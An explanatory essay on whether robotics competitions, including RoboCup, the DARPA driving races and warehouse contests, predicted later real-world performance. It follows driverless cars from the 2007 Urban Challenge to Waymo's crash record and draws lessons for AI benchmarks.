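# Do robotics competitions predict real-world capability? The record in driving, warehouse picking and humanoid robots, and what AI evaluations can learn from it

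## What is a robotics competition, and what would it mean for its results to predict anything?

A robotics competition is an event where robots attempt tasks for a published score, under rules and at a time and place that an organiser has chosen in advance. Some competitions are sports, such as robot football. Others imitate work, such as driving across a desert, taking goods off a warehouse shelf or searching a damaged building. Ordinary work isn't staged in this way, so it is an open question whether a robot's score predicts much about how the same kind of robot will later perform on public roads, in warehouses or in factories.

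A similar doubt applies to AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found that commonsense tests of language models predicted performance on some related tasks but not on others. Robotics has a longer record, and its outcomes are easier to see.

### Who runs the contests, and why

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, announced its first robot contest in 1991 and held it in San Jose in July 1992. RoboCup, a yearly robot football tournament, followed in 1997, and in 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran its first desert race for driverless vehicles. The events share a format and some participants. AAAI reports that Sebastian Thrun, who led the team that won the 2005 DARPA race, said failures at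 the 1994 AAAI contest pushed him towards the probabilistic methods used in the winning car.

Organisers hold robotics competitions for different reasons. Researchers want a common benchmark as well as public attention. *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* (Anderson, Baltes and Cheng, 2011) lists scientific rigour and public inspiration among the reasons for holding contests, and acknowledges that the two can conflict. RoboCup kept using Sony's robot dogs long after Sony stopped making them, partly because the public found them cute. Foundations and governments use prize money to draw teams to a problem they consider neglected. The ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a contest from 2018 to 2022 for robots that a distant person could operate as a substitute body, offered $10 million across its semifinals and finals. Ninety-nine teams registered and 17 reached the finals, according to *Analysis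 and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (Hauser, Watson and colleagues, 2024). Potential buyers also run contests, such as one for cleaning robots held by Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company.

### The case for contests as benchmarks

The word "benchmark" first referred to fixing a rifle to a bench and comparing the spread of several identical shots, according to *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023). Fixing the rifle keeps the marksman's skill from affecting the result. Robotics research has had trouble finding an equivalent. Behnke (2006), in *Robot Competitions*, complained that researchers typically report results for one robot, on tasks they picked themselves, in the lab where they built it. Nobody can compare such results across labs. A video of a robot succeeding once doesn't show that it would succeed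 every time, or under slightly less controlled conditions.

A contest removes some of these freedoms. Every team faces the same task, away from home, at a time it did not choose. The task also tests a whole system. A football robot has to see the ball, decide what to do, and move without falling over, and a brilliant vision program is no use if a motor fails. Behnke acknowledged that when one robot beats another, observers often cannot tell which component made the difference, so he wanted contests to include separate tests of subsystems.

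Anderson and colleagues also argue that brittle solutions tend to break in a contest, because it takes place in a real room or field where no programmer can anticipate everything that will happen. The deadline means that a team must be able to maintain and adapt its machine on the day. Researchers seldom publish experiments that went badly, but they cannot quietly drop a negative result when their robot falls over in front of an audience.

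These are good reasons to trust a contest score more than a lab demonstration, but weaker reasons to trust it as a forecast. Behnke took Team Osaka's three consecutive wins of RoboCup's overall humanoid award as a sign that the contest measured performance objectively despite the luck in football. Repeated wins do suggest that the event measures something stable, but they don't show whether it matters outside football. Neither paper checks scores against later results in paid work. Both papers also come from insiders. Behnke drew up the league's rules and his team placed second in the ranking for that award, and Anderson and colleagues helped run one of the contests they recommend.

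### Tuning to the event

The usual worry is that teams build robots for the contest rather than for the job. An early example is Scarecrow, which a father and his young son designed solely for the 1992 AAAI competition. It had no map or camera. It moved around the ring more or less at random and registered a find when its antennae touched steel wool that its builders had wrapped around each target pole, which closed a circuit. Scarecrow would have been useless in any building without steel wool, but it found seven of the ten poles in twenty minutes and outscored entries from NASA and IBM that day.

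Anderson and colleagues describe the same habit at RoboCup. In the league for small wheeled robots, success came to depend heavily on fast drives, devices that could kick the ball hard from anywhere, and a bar that kept the ball moving with the robot. None of these has a counterpart in human football. In the 2005 rescue contest, a team could multiply its score by detecting one simulated victim several times with different sensors, so teams had an incentive to add more sensors. Teams also influence the rules, and a team that has invested in a specialised device has good reason to keep it legal.

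Their remedy is to test a single robot on many skills. In HuroCup, the humanoid contest they helped to run, it must sprint, climb, lift weights and throw a ball, so hardware that helps in one event tends to be useless extra weight in the next. When about half of the teams in 2004 relied on infrared distance sensors to get around obstacles, the organisers at first added holes and gates, which such sensors detect poorly, rather than banning the sensors. Fewer teams used them afterwards. Varied events make narrow tricks less useful, but they are still athletic events and not a representative sample of the tasks in any real job.

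Better rules may not remove a deeper constraint. To compare robots fairly, an organiser has to give them the same task under repeatable conditions, but real workplaces are neither uniform nor repeatable. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* that competitions fall short of real operating conditions for this reason. (Behnke, one of the co-authors, had called contests "ideal benchmarks" twenty years earlier.) The team spent three years evaluating robots that cleaned a park, cleaned a pedestrian underpass and assisted visitors in a library, and judged safety, cost and behaviour towards people as well as the task itself. This approach made the robots harder to compare. The team did not rank them, and says that direct numerical comparison between them remained limited.

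### Predictive validity, and four things to predict

Psychologists developed the idea of predictive validity, which is how well a test result predicts a later outcome that people care about. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a study of it in which an investigator gives a test, later obtains a separate measure of the outcome of interest (the "criterion"), and computes the correlation between them. In the paper's example, an employer with no interest in blocks gives applicants a test with blocks because the score may predict something about the job.

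As in this example, a robotics contest need not resemble a job to predict performance in it, and a close resemblance does not guarantee that it will. Cronbach and Meehl treat resemblance separately, as content validity, which requires the tester to define the whole range of relevant situations and sample from it systematically. Contest organisers do not usually do this. They choose tasks that fit the venue and the day. The tasks must also be hard enough to interest participants but achievable by the best teams, a dilemma that Hauser and colleagues describe.

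"Did the contest predict what happened?" is still too coarse a question, because a contest might foretell at least four different things:

- Ranking: who leads. The scoreboard offers this forecast directly, although the firms that later dominate may never have entered.
- Level: how well the machines will work. A score bears on this only if the contest was about as hard as the job. Organisers also adjust the difficulty as robots improve, so scores from different years may not be comparable.
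- Timing: when people will put the machines to work. No scoreboard contains a date. Observers supply one by combining the result with some view of how fast the technology improves.
- Obstacle: what will hold the machines back. The evidence here is the way the robots failed, which can be more informative than the order in which they finished.

An invented case shows how a competition can predict some of these things and not others. Suppose six teams bring robots to a hotel to make beds. The best robot makes nine beds out of ten, most teams lose points on badly folded corners, and the organiser tells reporters that hotels will use such machines within three years. Hotels start buying them after ten years, and the company that grew out of the winning team sells the most. The ranking was right, but the organiser's forecast was seven years too early. The level of performance is harder to judge,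 because the commercial robots finish 99 beds in 100, but only in rooms that guests have vacated. The competition also pointed to the wrong obstacle. Engineers solved the corners quickly but needed a decade to deal with the phones, passports and pyjamas that guests leave among the sheets, a problem that didn't arise in the competition because the organiser had laid out clean beds.

People could cite the winner to praise that contest or the date to dismiss it. Even the correct ranking deserves caution, since picking one of the six names at random would have had a one in six chance of producing the same leader.

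### What to compare the scores with

The other half of the comparison is the deployment record, which consists of measured results from robots doing paid or operational work, including volume, speed, failures, human help and cost. Deployment means that somebody relies on the robot's output in the normal course of business or public service. Videos don't qualify, for the reasons Behnke gives, and neither do pilots, even at a real site with real goods. A pilot is still meant to test whether the machine works, the supplier may choose the site and keep engineers beside the robot, and the customer can end the pilot without disrupting its operations. Pilots can give useful evidence about level, at that site and under those conditions. Like pilots, the park and library trials that Memmesheimer and colleagues ran were more realistic than a contest but fell short of deployment, because an expert panel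 was still evaluating the robots.

Any deployment figure also depends on the operating domain, meaning the places and conditions in which a system is meant to work. The hotel robots above, for example, are meant to work in vacated rooms. A company can raise its success rate by improving the robot or by shrinking the domain, and readers can't tell which it did from the success rate alone.

Comparisons between contest and company results also go wrong when the two count human help differently. An intervention is any human help during operation, such as a reset, a remote instruction or a physical rescue. Teleoperation is control of a robot, in whole or in part, by a person at a distance. Both are legitimate. Surgeons and bomb disposal teams routinely use teleoperated robots, and the Avatar XPRIZE was a teleoperation contest in which judges with at most an hour's training had to operate the robots.

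Some organisers write human help into the score. Serra, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions*, report on a European contest held in Nancy in November 2024, in which each completed step of a task earned

*l* × (*b* × (1 + *q*/50) − *p*)

points. Here *b* is the base score for the step, *q* is a referee's mark out of 10 for qualities such as fluency, *p* is a penalty for faults such as collisions, and *l* is a multiplier between 0 and 1 that is lower if the robot relied on teleoperation or on artificial landmarks. Take a base of 100, a mark of 5 and a penalty of 10. A fully autonomous robot (*l* = 1) earns 100 points. If the organisers set *l* at 0.5 for teleoperation, a teleoperated robot that performs identically earns 50.

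So far the score follows the quality of the work. But the organisers also wanted teams to share technology, so they multiplied the score for a step by ten if the robot used a component from another team. That other team then took a quarter of the points. With one borrowed component, the teleoperated robot keeps 375 points and easily beats the autonomous one. The rule made sense for a contest about sharing, but it makes the final table a misleading measure of how well the robots worked. The scores for individual steps are a better measure.

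Reliability is how rarely a system fails over many repetitions, as distinct from the best it can do once. Roboticists have often been vague about it. *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?* (2020) objects that the statement "my robot worked" leaves out how many times it worked and under what conditions. Contest results can also obscure reliability. In the last stage of the 1992 AAAI event, the University of Michigan's robot Carmel first ran the wrong course because a team member had typed the wrong command, then lost its bearings on the second attempt. The judges allowed a third attempt, which the original rules did not provide for. Carmel ran the course perfectly, in the fastest time of all, and took first place in that phase. The result was a fair measure of the best the robot could do, but a warehouse manager would also need to know about the two failed runs.

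### Limits of the evidence

Cronbach and Meehl's method requires many subjects who take the same test and are then measured against the same criterion. Robotics has nothing close to that. *Research Challenges and Progress in Robotic Grasping and Manipulation Competitions* (2021) lists object-handling contests in disaster response, reconfigurable factory cells, warehouse picking, convenience stores and homes. Most ran for only a few years. A correlation across such different events would mean very little, so the evidence has to come from individual cases.

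The machines also change in the years between a contest and a working product, as engineers replace the sensors, the software and often the whole design. Researchers can trace a team, a technique or a type of robot from the contest to the product, but seldom the robot that earned the score.

Voluntary entry distorts rankings in particular, because the winner is only the best of the entrants and the strongest firms may stay away. The blog post *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* suggests that a real comparison of the leading commercial humanoids would have to resemble a human competition, such as a race to load a dishwasher in a test kitchen, but that major companies have too much to lose and too little to gain by taking part.

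The choice of cases also introduces bias. Hauser and colleagues name DARPA's driving contests and Amazon's warehouse contest as notable for their commercial impact, and these are among the contests with the most later evidence. Contests that led nowhere leave less evidence, so studying the famous ones probably makes contests in general look better than they are. There is also no control group to show how the same technology would have developed without the contest, so it is hard to tell whether a contest predicted an industry or helped create it by drawing money and engineers to the problem.

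## What did the DARPA driving races test, and how did the cars do?

DARPA held three races for driverless vehicles, two across the Mojave Desert in 2004 and 2005 and one on the streets of a disused air base in 2007. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the US military's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Research prototypes at the time often moved very slowly, and DARPA wanted vehicles that could average 15 to 20 miles per hour over rough ground.

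### The desert races

In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself over a 142-mile route fastest, provided it finished in under ten hours. There was no second prize. Nobody could drive the route beforehand, and under the rules teams received its coordinates only two hours before the start.

The race took place on 13 March 2004, according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004). Of the 106 teams that applied, 15 reached the race, and two of those withdrew before the start. Four vehicles never got clear of the starting area, and another flipped over at its first right-angled turn. Sandstorm, from Carnegie Mellon University, went furthest, covering 7.4 miles before it left the track on a mountain switchback and caught on a bank of earth.

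The second race, on 8 October 2005, had a 132-mile course, the same ten-hour limit and a $2 million prize. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds, ahead of Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm (7:04:50) and H1ghlander (7:14:00) and the Gray Team's KAT-5 (7:30:16), according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Five robots finish DARPA racecourse* (2005). DARPA halted the fifth, Oshkosh's truck TerraMax, at sunset for the safety of the crew following it, and it finished the next day in an unofficial 12 hours and 51 minutes, SpaceDaily reported.

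The distances driven in the 2004 race were a poor guide to what the technology could do 19 months later. At least 21 of the 23 finalists in the 2005 race drove further than Sandstorm had in 2004.

DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that scores from its earlier checks on the 2005 entrants, including three runs over a 200-metre obstacle course, correlated well with performance in the final. H1ghlander earned the first starting place in qualifying and came third, while Stanley started second and won. The earlier results did have predictive validity, but this is a modest case because the same teams were attempting a longer version of a similar task a few months later.

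### The rules and results of 2007

The third race, the Urban Challenge, took place on 3 November 2007 at the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California. AutomationDirect's *Team Mojavaton tackles DARPA's latest Urban Challenge* (2007), written before the event, described the task as completing a 60-mile urban course safely in less than six hours. Vehicles could drive at up to 30 miles per hour and had to obey California traffic law among other moving cars. DARPA gave the teams a digital map a day or two ahead, showing the positions of lanes, intersections and parking spaces. It gave them the list of checkpoints each vehicle had to visit five minutes before that vehicle's launch.

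Eighty-nine teams registered. DARPA used technical papers and site visits to narrow them to about 35, which then spent eight days on three test courses at the base. On course A, vehicles had to merge into and turn across dense traffic. On course B, they had to follow a 2.8-mile route past parked cars and other obstacles, then pull into a parking space and back out. Course C had four-way stops and unexpected roadblocks. The robots hit only one of the cars that DARPA supplied as traffic during the tests, according to an archived DARPA account. Eleven teams advanced to the final.

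Officials along the course noted driving errors, which DARPA converted into time penalties, so the fastest vehicle would not necessarily win. A single unsafe or illegal manoeuvre could eliminate a team. A chase car followed each robot, and its driver could pause the robot by radio or, in an extreme case, shut off its engine.

Six of the eleven cars finished. Carnegie Mellon's new vehicle, Boss, won in 4 hours, 10 minutes and 20 seconds. Stanford's Junior was about 19 minutes behind and Virginia Tech's Odin 26 minutes behind, according to Boss's builders (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008, *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*). The other three finishers, Little Ben (University of Pennsylvania), Talos (MIT) and Skynet (Cornell), all needed some human intervention.

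DARPA has published conflicting accounts of which vehicle crossed the finish line first. Its archived page says that Junior did, at 1:43 p.m., with Boss a minute behind. Its current page says that Boss crossed at 1:43 and Junior 19 minutes later. The archived page is more likely to be right, because MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* also has Junior arriving first, and lists Junior as the second vehicle to start and Boss as the ninth. The current page probably confuses the difference in running time with the gap at the finish.

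It is also unclear how many vehicles met the six-hour limit. The best available evidence, an apparent repost of a *DARPA Urban Challenge live blog* (2007), is weak, but it suggests that four did. An entry at 3:30 p.m. says that Little Ben had finished but that MIT and Cornell could no longer make the limit, even allowing for stoppages and later starts.

### How Boss worked

Boss was a Chevrolet Tahoe with 17 sensors. The main one was a lidar on the roof, which measured distances all around the car with laser beams. Radars tracked other vehicles at longer range, and two sensor pods could swivel to cover side roads. The software estimated the car's location from satellite positioning and motion sensors, then refined the estimate by using downward-pointing lasers to find the lane markings.

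The software used these readings to build a model of the car's surroundings, made up of the road map, a grid of fixed obstacles, and a list of moving vehicles. The model represented each vehicle as a rectangle with a speed and a predicted path for the next few seconds.

To track moving vehicles, Boss's software first filtered out errors typical of each sensor, such as false radar echoes. It then combined the remaining data and discarded any detection that was too far from a road or that the obstacle data did not support. It predicted where a vehicle would go by extending its current motion over short intervals and using the road layout over longer ones. The software treated anything that had recently moved and was in a lane or parking area as a vehicle, regardless of appearance, so Boss would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car.

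A route planner compared routes to the next checkpoint, accounting for speed limits, blocked roads and the time a U-turn or lane change would take. For the next stretch of driving, another planner generated a set of short paths along the lane, some ending further left and some further right, and chose one based on smoothness, distance from obstacles and closeness to the middle of the lane.

At a four-way stop, the first vehicle to arrive goes first. Boss's software recorded arrivals by stop line rather than by vehicle, noting when a front bumper entered a zone just behind each line. A car therefore kept its turn even if the sensors briefly lost it. If nobody moved for ten seconds, Boss went ahead at no more than 5 miles per hour.

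Crossing or joining moving traffic required a calculation. For each approaching car the software computed

*T* = *d* / *v*

where *d* is the car's distance from the point where the two paths would meet, and *v* is its estimated speed plus one standard deviation, to allow for measurement error. Boss could go only if *T* had exceeded the time it needed for the manoeuvre, in every relevant lane, for at least one second. Suppose that a car is 60 metres away and that its estimated speed is 10 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 2. Then *T* is 60/12, or 5 seconds. If Boss needs 5.5 seconds it waits, although the unadjusted estimate would have given it 6.

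### Why error recovery mattered

The team assumed that some of this software would fail during the race, so it wrote another system to get the car moving again. If the planner could not find a path, or the car advanced less than ten metres in 90 seconds, this system set a temporary goal, and it allowed riskier manoeuvres after each failure. On an ordinary road it first tried points 20, 30 and 40 metres ahead. If none worked, the car backed up ten metres to get a different view and tried again. If that failed too, it could make a U-turn and take another route. If the car had not moved a metre in five minutes, a separate program made it move a small distance at random.

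Boss's recovery system activated 17 times during the final. Its first attempt worked in 14 cases, and an onlooker generally wouldn't have noticed. The other three took up more than half of the 11 minutes Boss spent in recovery. In one incident, a car ahead of Boss left a stop line, but a bug kept that car in the planner's data. Boss sat still until the recovery system turned it around, and the detour added 2.7 kilometres.

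Urmson and colleagues call this robustness a key element of the win, and the speed figures support that. Boss averaged 22.5 kilometres per hour, and the highest possible average on that course was 26.2 in simulation. A team could therefore gain only a limited advantage by driving faster, but it would lose the race if its vehicle got stuck and couldn't recover.

Boss, which won the 2007 Urban Challenge, nearly failed to finish. It swerved to avoid an oncoming robot that it had wrongly detected as entering its lane, and ended up close to a concrete wall. DARPA then paused every robot because of a problem elsewhere. After the restart, Boss's software could not find a safe way out, and the car turned its wheels on the spot for about a minute until its position estimate happened to shift by two centimetres. The software then calculated that there was just enough room to pass, and Boss drove on.

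The race also rewarded cars for recovering from problems without human help, a skill that a commercial operator might not need. Boss's builders estimated that human help on three occasions would have saved about 15 minutes, and they suggested that future vehicles ask a person for help instead of relying on elaborate recovery software.

### What went wrong on the course

Almost half of the field was out of the 2007 urban race by mid-morning. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon took the top two places, as they had in the 2005 desert race, but among lower-placed teams, success in the desert was a poor guide to success in town. TerraMax managed 1.2 miles in the 2004 desert race, when it repeatedly backed away from roadside bushes, and completed the whole course in 2005. In 2007 it went astray in a parking lot, and DARPA stopped it moments before it would have driven into a building. Cornell covered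 only nine miles in the 2005 race but finished in 2007.

About four and a half hours into the race, Skynet and Talos collided. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs the accident from the two teams' pooled logs.

Skynet was turning onto the main circuit. Its software had represented the lane as straight segments between map coordinates, which cut off part of the bend, and concrete barriers took up much of the remaining space. Small measurement errors were enough to make the turn appear impossible, so the car kept stopping and starting. Then a false obstacle appeared in its data, and its recovery routine made it reverse towards the stop line.

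Talos was behind Skynet. A bug had made Talos's lane three metres too wide in its internal map, so it drove around Skynet's chase car when it should have queued. Talos's software treated objects as moving only above 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), because a moving sensor can make stationary objects seem to move. Skynet was moving at half that speed, so Talos planned a path around it as if it were a fixed obstacle, and pulled in just ahead. Skynet had started forward again, and its software ignored Talos because Talos was outside its lane. The cars collided at about walking pace, with only minor scrapes, and both finished.

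Fixing the lane bug might have prevented this accident, but Fletcher and colleagues argue that most of the other causes were difficult trade-offs. A lower speed threshold, for instance, would have made Talos react to more cars that weren't there. They also attribute the collision partly to the qualifying round, for which both teams had tuned their vehicles to get into lane quickly. That made sense on course A, which had oncoming traffic, but the collision happened on a one-way road, where there was no need to hurry.

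Urmson and colleagues counted this as the only collision between vehicles in the final. Fletcher and colleagues list a second, between Talos and the German entry Caroline, as well as five close calls. In one, DARPA staff paused Little Ben just before it could merge into a stopped robot. The people in the chase cars therefore helped keep the number of crashes low, so that number does not measure what the robots would have done alone.

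### What the course left out

Berger and Rumpe, who had organised the development of the competing car Caroline, point out in *Autonomous Driving-5 Years after the Urban Challenge* (2014) that the event explicitly excluded pedestrians and cyclists. Vehicles also did not have to detect traffic lights or signs. They had to stop where the law required, but could take the locations of stop lines from DARPA's map.

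The human traffic was unusual too. DARPA put 30 Ford Tauruses on the course, with safety cages and professional drivers. Urmson and colleagues mention 50 human-driven vehicles in their 2009 article, but DARPA's total of just over 50 includes the robots. They also note that there were no aggressive drivers and no bumper-to-bumper traffic. The professional drivers couldn't make eye contact with a robot, so some of them watched its front wheels to guess where it would go, and ordinary drivers might not have been so attentive.

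Because of these omissions, the race tested a much narrower range of driving conditions than the word "urban" suggests. Most of the omissions were sensible, since it would have been dangerous to put pedestrians among vehicles that sometimes failed to detect a slow-moving car.

### What an observer could have concluded that evening

On the evening of 3 November nobody knew who had won, because the judges were still working through the penalties. Regardless of the penalties, the main result was that three vehicles had driven for hours among other traffic, on streets closed to the public, without human intervention. Tony Tether, DARPA's director, rightly said that the races had dispelled the idea that this was impossible.

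The cars were still far worse than people at avoiding accidents. *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications* (McBride, Ivan and colleagues, 2008), written a few months after the 2007 race, roughly estimates one failure per 100 miles from the number of finishers in 2005 and 2007. It judges human drivers to be around 10,000 times better at avoiding even minor accidents. Most of the paper's writers were engineers at Ford and Delphi whose truck had been one of the eleven finalists, but an observer could have made the same estimate from the results on the night of the race. So few vehicles and miles cannot support a precise figure, but the gap is large enough that people would still be far better even if the estimate were well off.

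The result did not show when driverless cars would reach public roads, and the people closest to it were cautious about predicting a date. MIT Technology Review reported a consensus that the technology would reach farming and mining vehicles within a few years, but that fully autonomous consumer cars were probably at least a decade away. McBride and colleagues rejected predictions of production models by 2015.

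The failures were the best clues to what would hold the cars back. Boss, Skynet and Talos all drove long distances competently, then got into trouble because they detected things that were not there or wrongly predicted what another vehicle would do. Boss's builders also thought it would be hard to prove that such a car was safe. They had tested it in more than 250 driving scenarios, but warned that it was too easy to "teach to the test", and they knew of no formal method that could verify a vehicle's behaviour in the real world. The races did not show how the cars would cope with pedestrians and cyclists.

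## How did driverless cars get from the races to public roads?

*MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) reports that after the 2007 race, many people declared fully autonomous driving a "solved problem" and assumed that carmakers would sort out the few remaining details. Ten years later, according to the paper, companies still normally tested their prototypes with a person ready to take the wheel. The public could not hail a car without a human driver until 2020, thirteen years after the race.

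### From Google's project to a taxi service

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and later turned it into Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. Chris Urmson, who had led the technical work on Boss, ran the project for several years. In September 2012 California passed a law that let companies test self-driving cars on its roads with a licensed driver at the wheel, according to the Mountain View Voice (2012).

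Waymo's driverless taxis began carrying members of the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. These dates come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was ahead of Waymo for a time, because it was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major city. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then dragged the victim along the road. Brooks writes that Cruise was not entirely forthcoming about its safety problems, including this one. Authorities ordered its cars off the streets. They were also worried about the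 cars causing traffic jams and obstructing emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). GM suspended the service in late 2023 and closed Cruise in December 2024.

Waymo kept growing. It drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. By October 2026 it had about 4,000 cars and was selling more than half a million rides a week, Stumpf reported in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). Stumpf puts the number of cities at 15, while Compton, in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026), puts it at 14. The plan for 20,000 cars comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the news site Semafor, and earlier plans in this industry have a mixed record.

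### The forecasts

Two months after the race, GM's head of research, Larry Burns, said the company would test driverless cars by 2015 and have them on the road around 2018, according to CBS News' *Are You Ready For Cars Driving Themselves?* Sebastian Thrun, co-leader of the Stanford team, thought this was technically possible but wasn't confident such cars would be in showrooms within a decade. That same week, reporters expected GM's chief executive to give a longer timeline of 15 years, according to ABC News' *CES 2008* (2008).

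Google's founders and managers were more optimistic. In 2012 Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand" the years until people could experience the technology. In January 2015 Urmson expected people to be using the cars on public roads in two to five years, though still as test vehicles. He refused to give a date for mass use, according to Claims Journal's *Google Expects Driverless Cars on Public Roads in 2 to 5 Years* (2015). Two months later he told a conference that his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not be taking a driving test in four and a half years, as the BBC's *TED 2015* (2015) reported. That was an aim rather than a forecast, but he again indicated about four years when asked that autumn how soon people would be able to buy such a car, according to Fortune (2015). Most car executives were then saying it would take a decade or more.

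The size of the error depends on whether success means a driverless ride open to the public or a driverless car that anyone can buy. Waymo's public rides began in 2020, but the automated systems widely on sale in July 2026 still required an alert driver, according to IIHS.

| Forecast | Year implied | Measured against public rides (2020) | Measured against cars on general sale (not by July 2026) |
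|---|---|---|---|
| GM's head of research, 2008 | 2018 | 2 years too early | at least 8 years too early |
| GM's chief executive, 2008 | by 2023 | correct | at least 3 years too early |
| Brin, 2012 | by 2017 | 3 years too early | made no forecast |
| Urmson, January 2015 | 2017 to 2020 | correct | made no forecast |
| Urmson, October 2015 | 2019 | 1 year too early | at least 7 years too early |
| Most car executives, 2015 | 2025 or later | at least 5 years too late | not yet wrong |

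The optimists did fairly well if their forecasts are judged by the date of the first public rides, and the executives were too pessimistic. But a service in one city is an easy test, and most of these forecasts were about cars for sale, which forecasters generally pictured a family owning and taking anywhere. Waymo instead built a taxi fleet, which it can confine to streets it knows and support with its own staff. This much smaller operating domain is probably the main reason driverless cars arrived as early as they did.

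### What the extra work consisted of

Google's engineers had to deal with the pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights that the 2007 course left out, and with people who ignored the rules. The company's monthly note *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) mentions people changing their minds, driving through red lights and making up their own rules of the road.

Fridman and colleagues described the difficulty as an extremely large number of unusual cases combined with an extremely small margin for error. Events that are rare for a single car happen often across a large fleet. Waymo says on its safety data page that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car is a regular event.

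Running a large fleet also exposes problems that a single car would never reveal. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation first. In a statement quoted by Brooks, the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, told the state regulator of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Waymo paused the service and changed the software to take account of outages.

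Waymo has had more trouble fixing how its cars behave around school buses. US drivers must stop for a bus with flashing red lights, but some Waymo cars slowed or stopped and then drove past. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025, and it issued a recall that December. On 9 November 2026 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, though Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March, as St-Pierre reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026).

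DARPA gave the racing teams a map, but Waymo has to make its own. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes how the company maps the streets and runs tests with specialist drivers at the wheel before it opens in a new place. The service therefore expands city by city.

Waymo's cars request help from people, as Boss's builders had suggested. A car in a confusing situation can contact a remote worker for more information about its surroundings. Brooks also describes an app through which Waymo pays people around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open.

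The same builders had lacked a formal way to prove that a car was safe. Waymo instead uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The company sets acceptance criteria and checks each new software release against them. Some of its evidence comes from simulation. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This kind of simulation tests the software only on crashes that people have had, not on new mistakes that a machine might make.

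Regulators had to develop their own methods. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses taxi services, began its driverless programmes in 2018 and expanded them in 2020. According to a CPUC decision on data reporting, for years it collected counts of collisions and citations but no detailed reports of cars that stopped when they should have been moving. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has published yearly "disengagement" reports, which record how often testers or their cars switched the automation off. The reports have never covered services with a deployment permit, such as Waymo's, and the DMV has proposed replacing them with more precise safety measures.

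### The crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
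| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's counts come from the crash reports that NHTSA requires every operator to file. The figures for human drivers come from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes.

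People also fail to report many crashes to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate, counting every 68 recorded crashes as 100. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not correct for underreporting in the other two categories.

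Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had about 404. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against an expected 93. The improvement was smallest in rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

For *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi company) and others filed from 2021 to 2024, and judged by hand whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met this test. Waymo's cars with no driver on board had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often.

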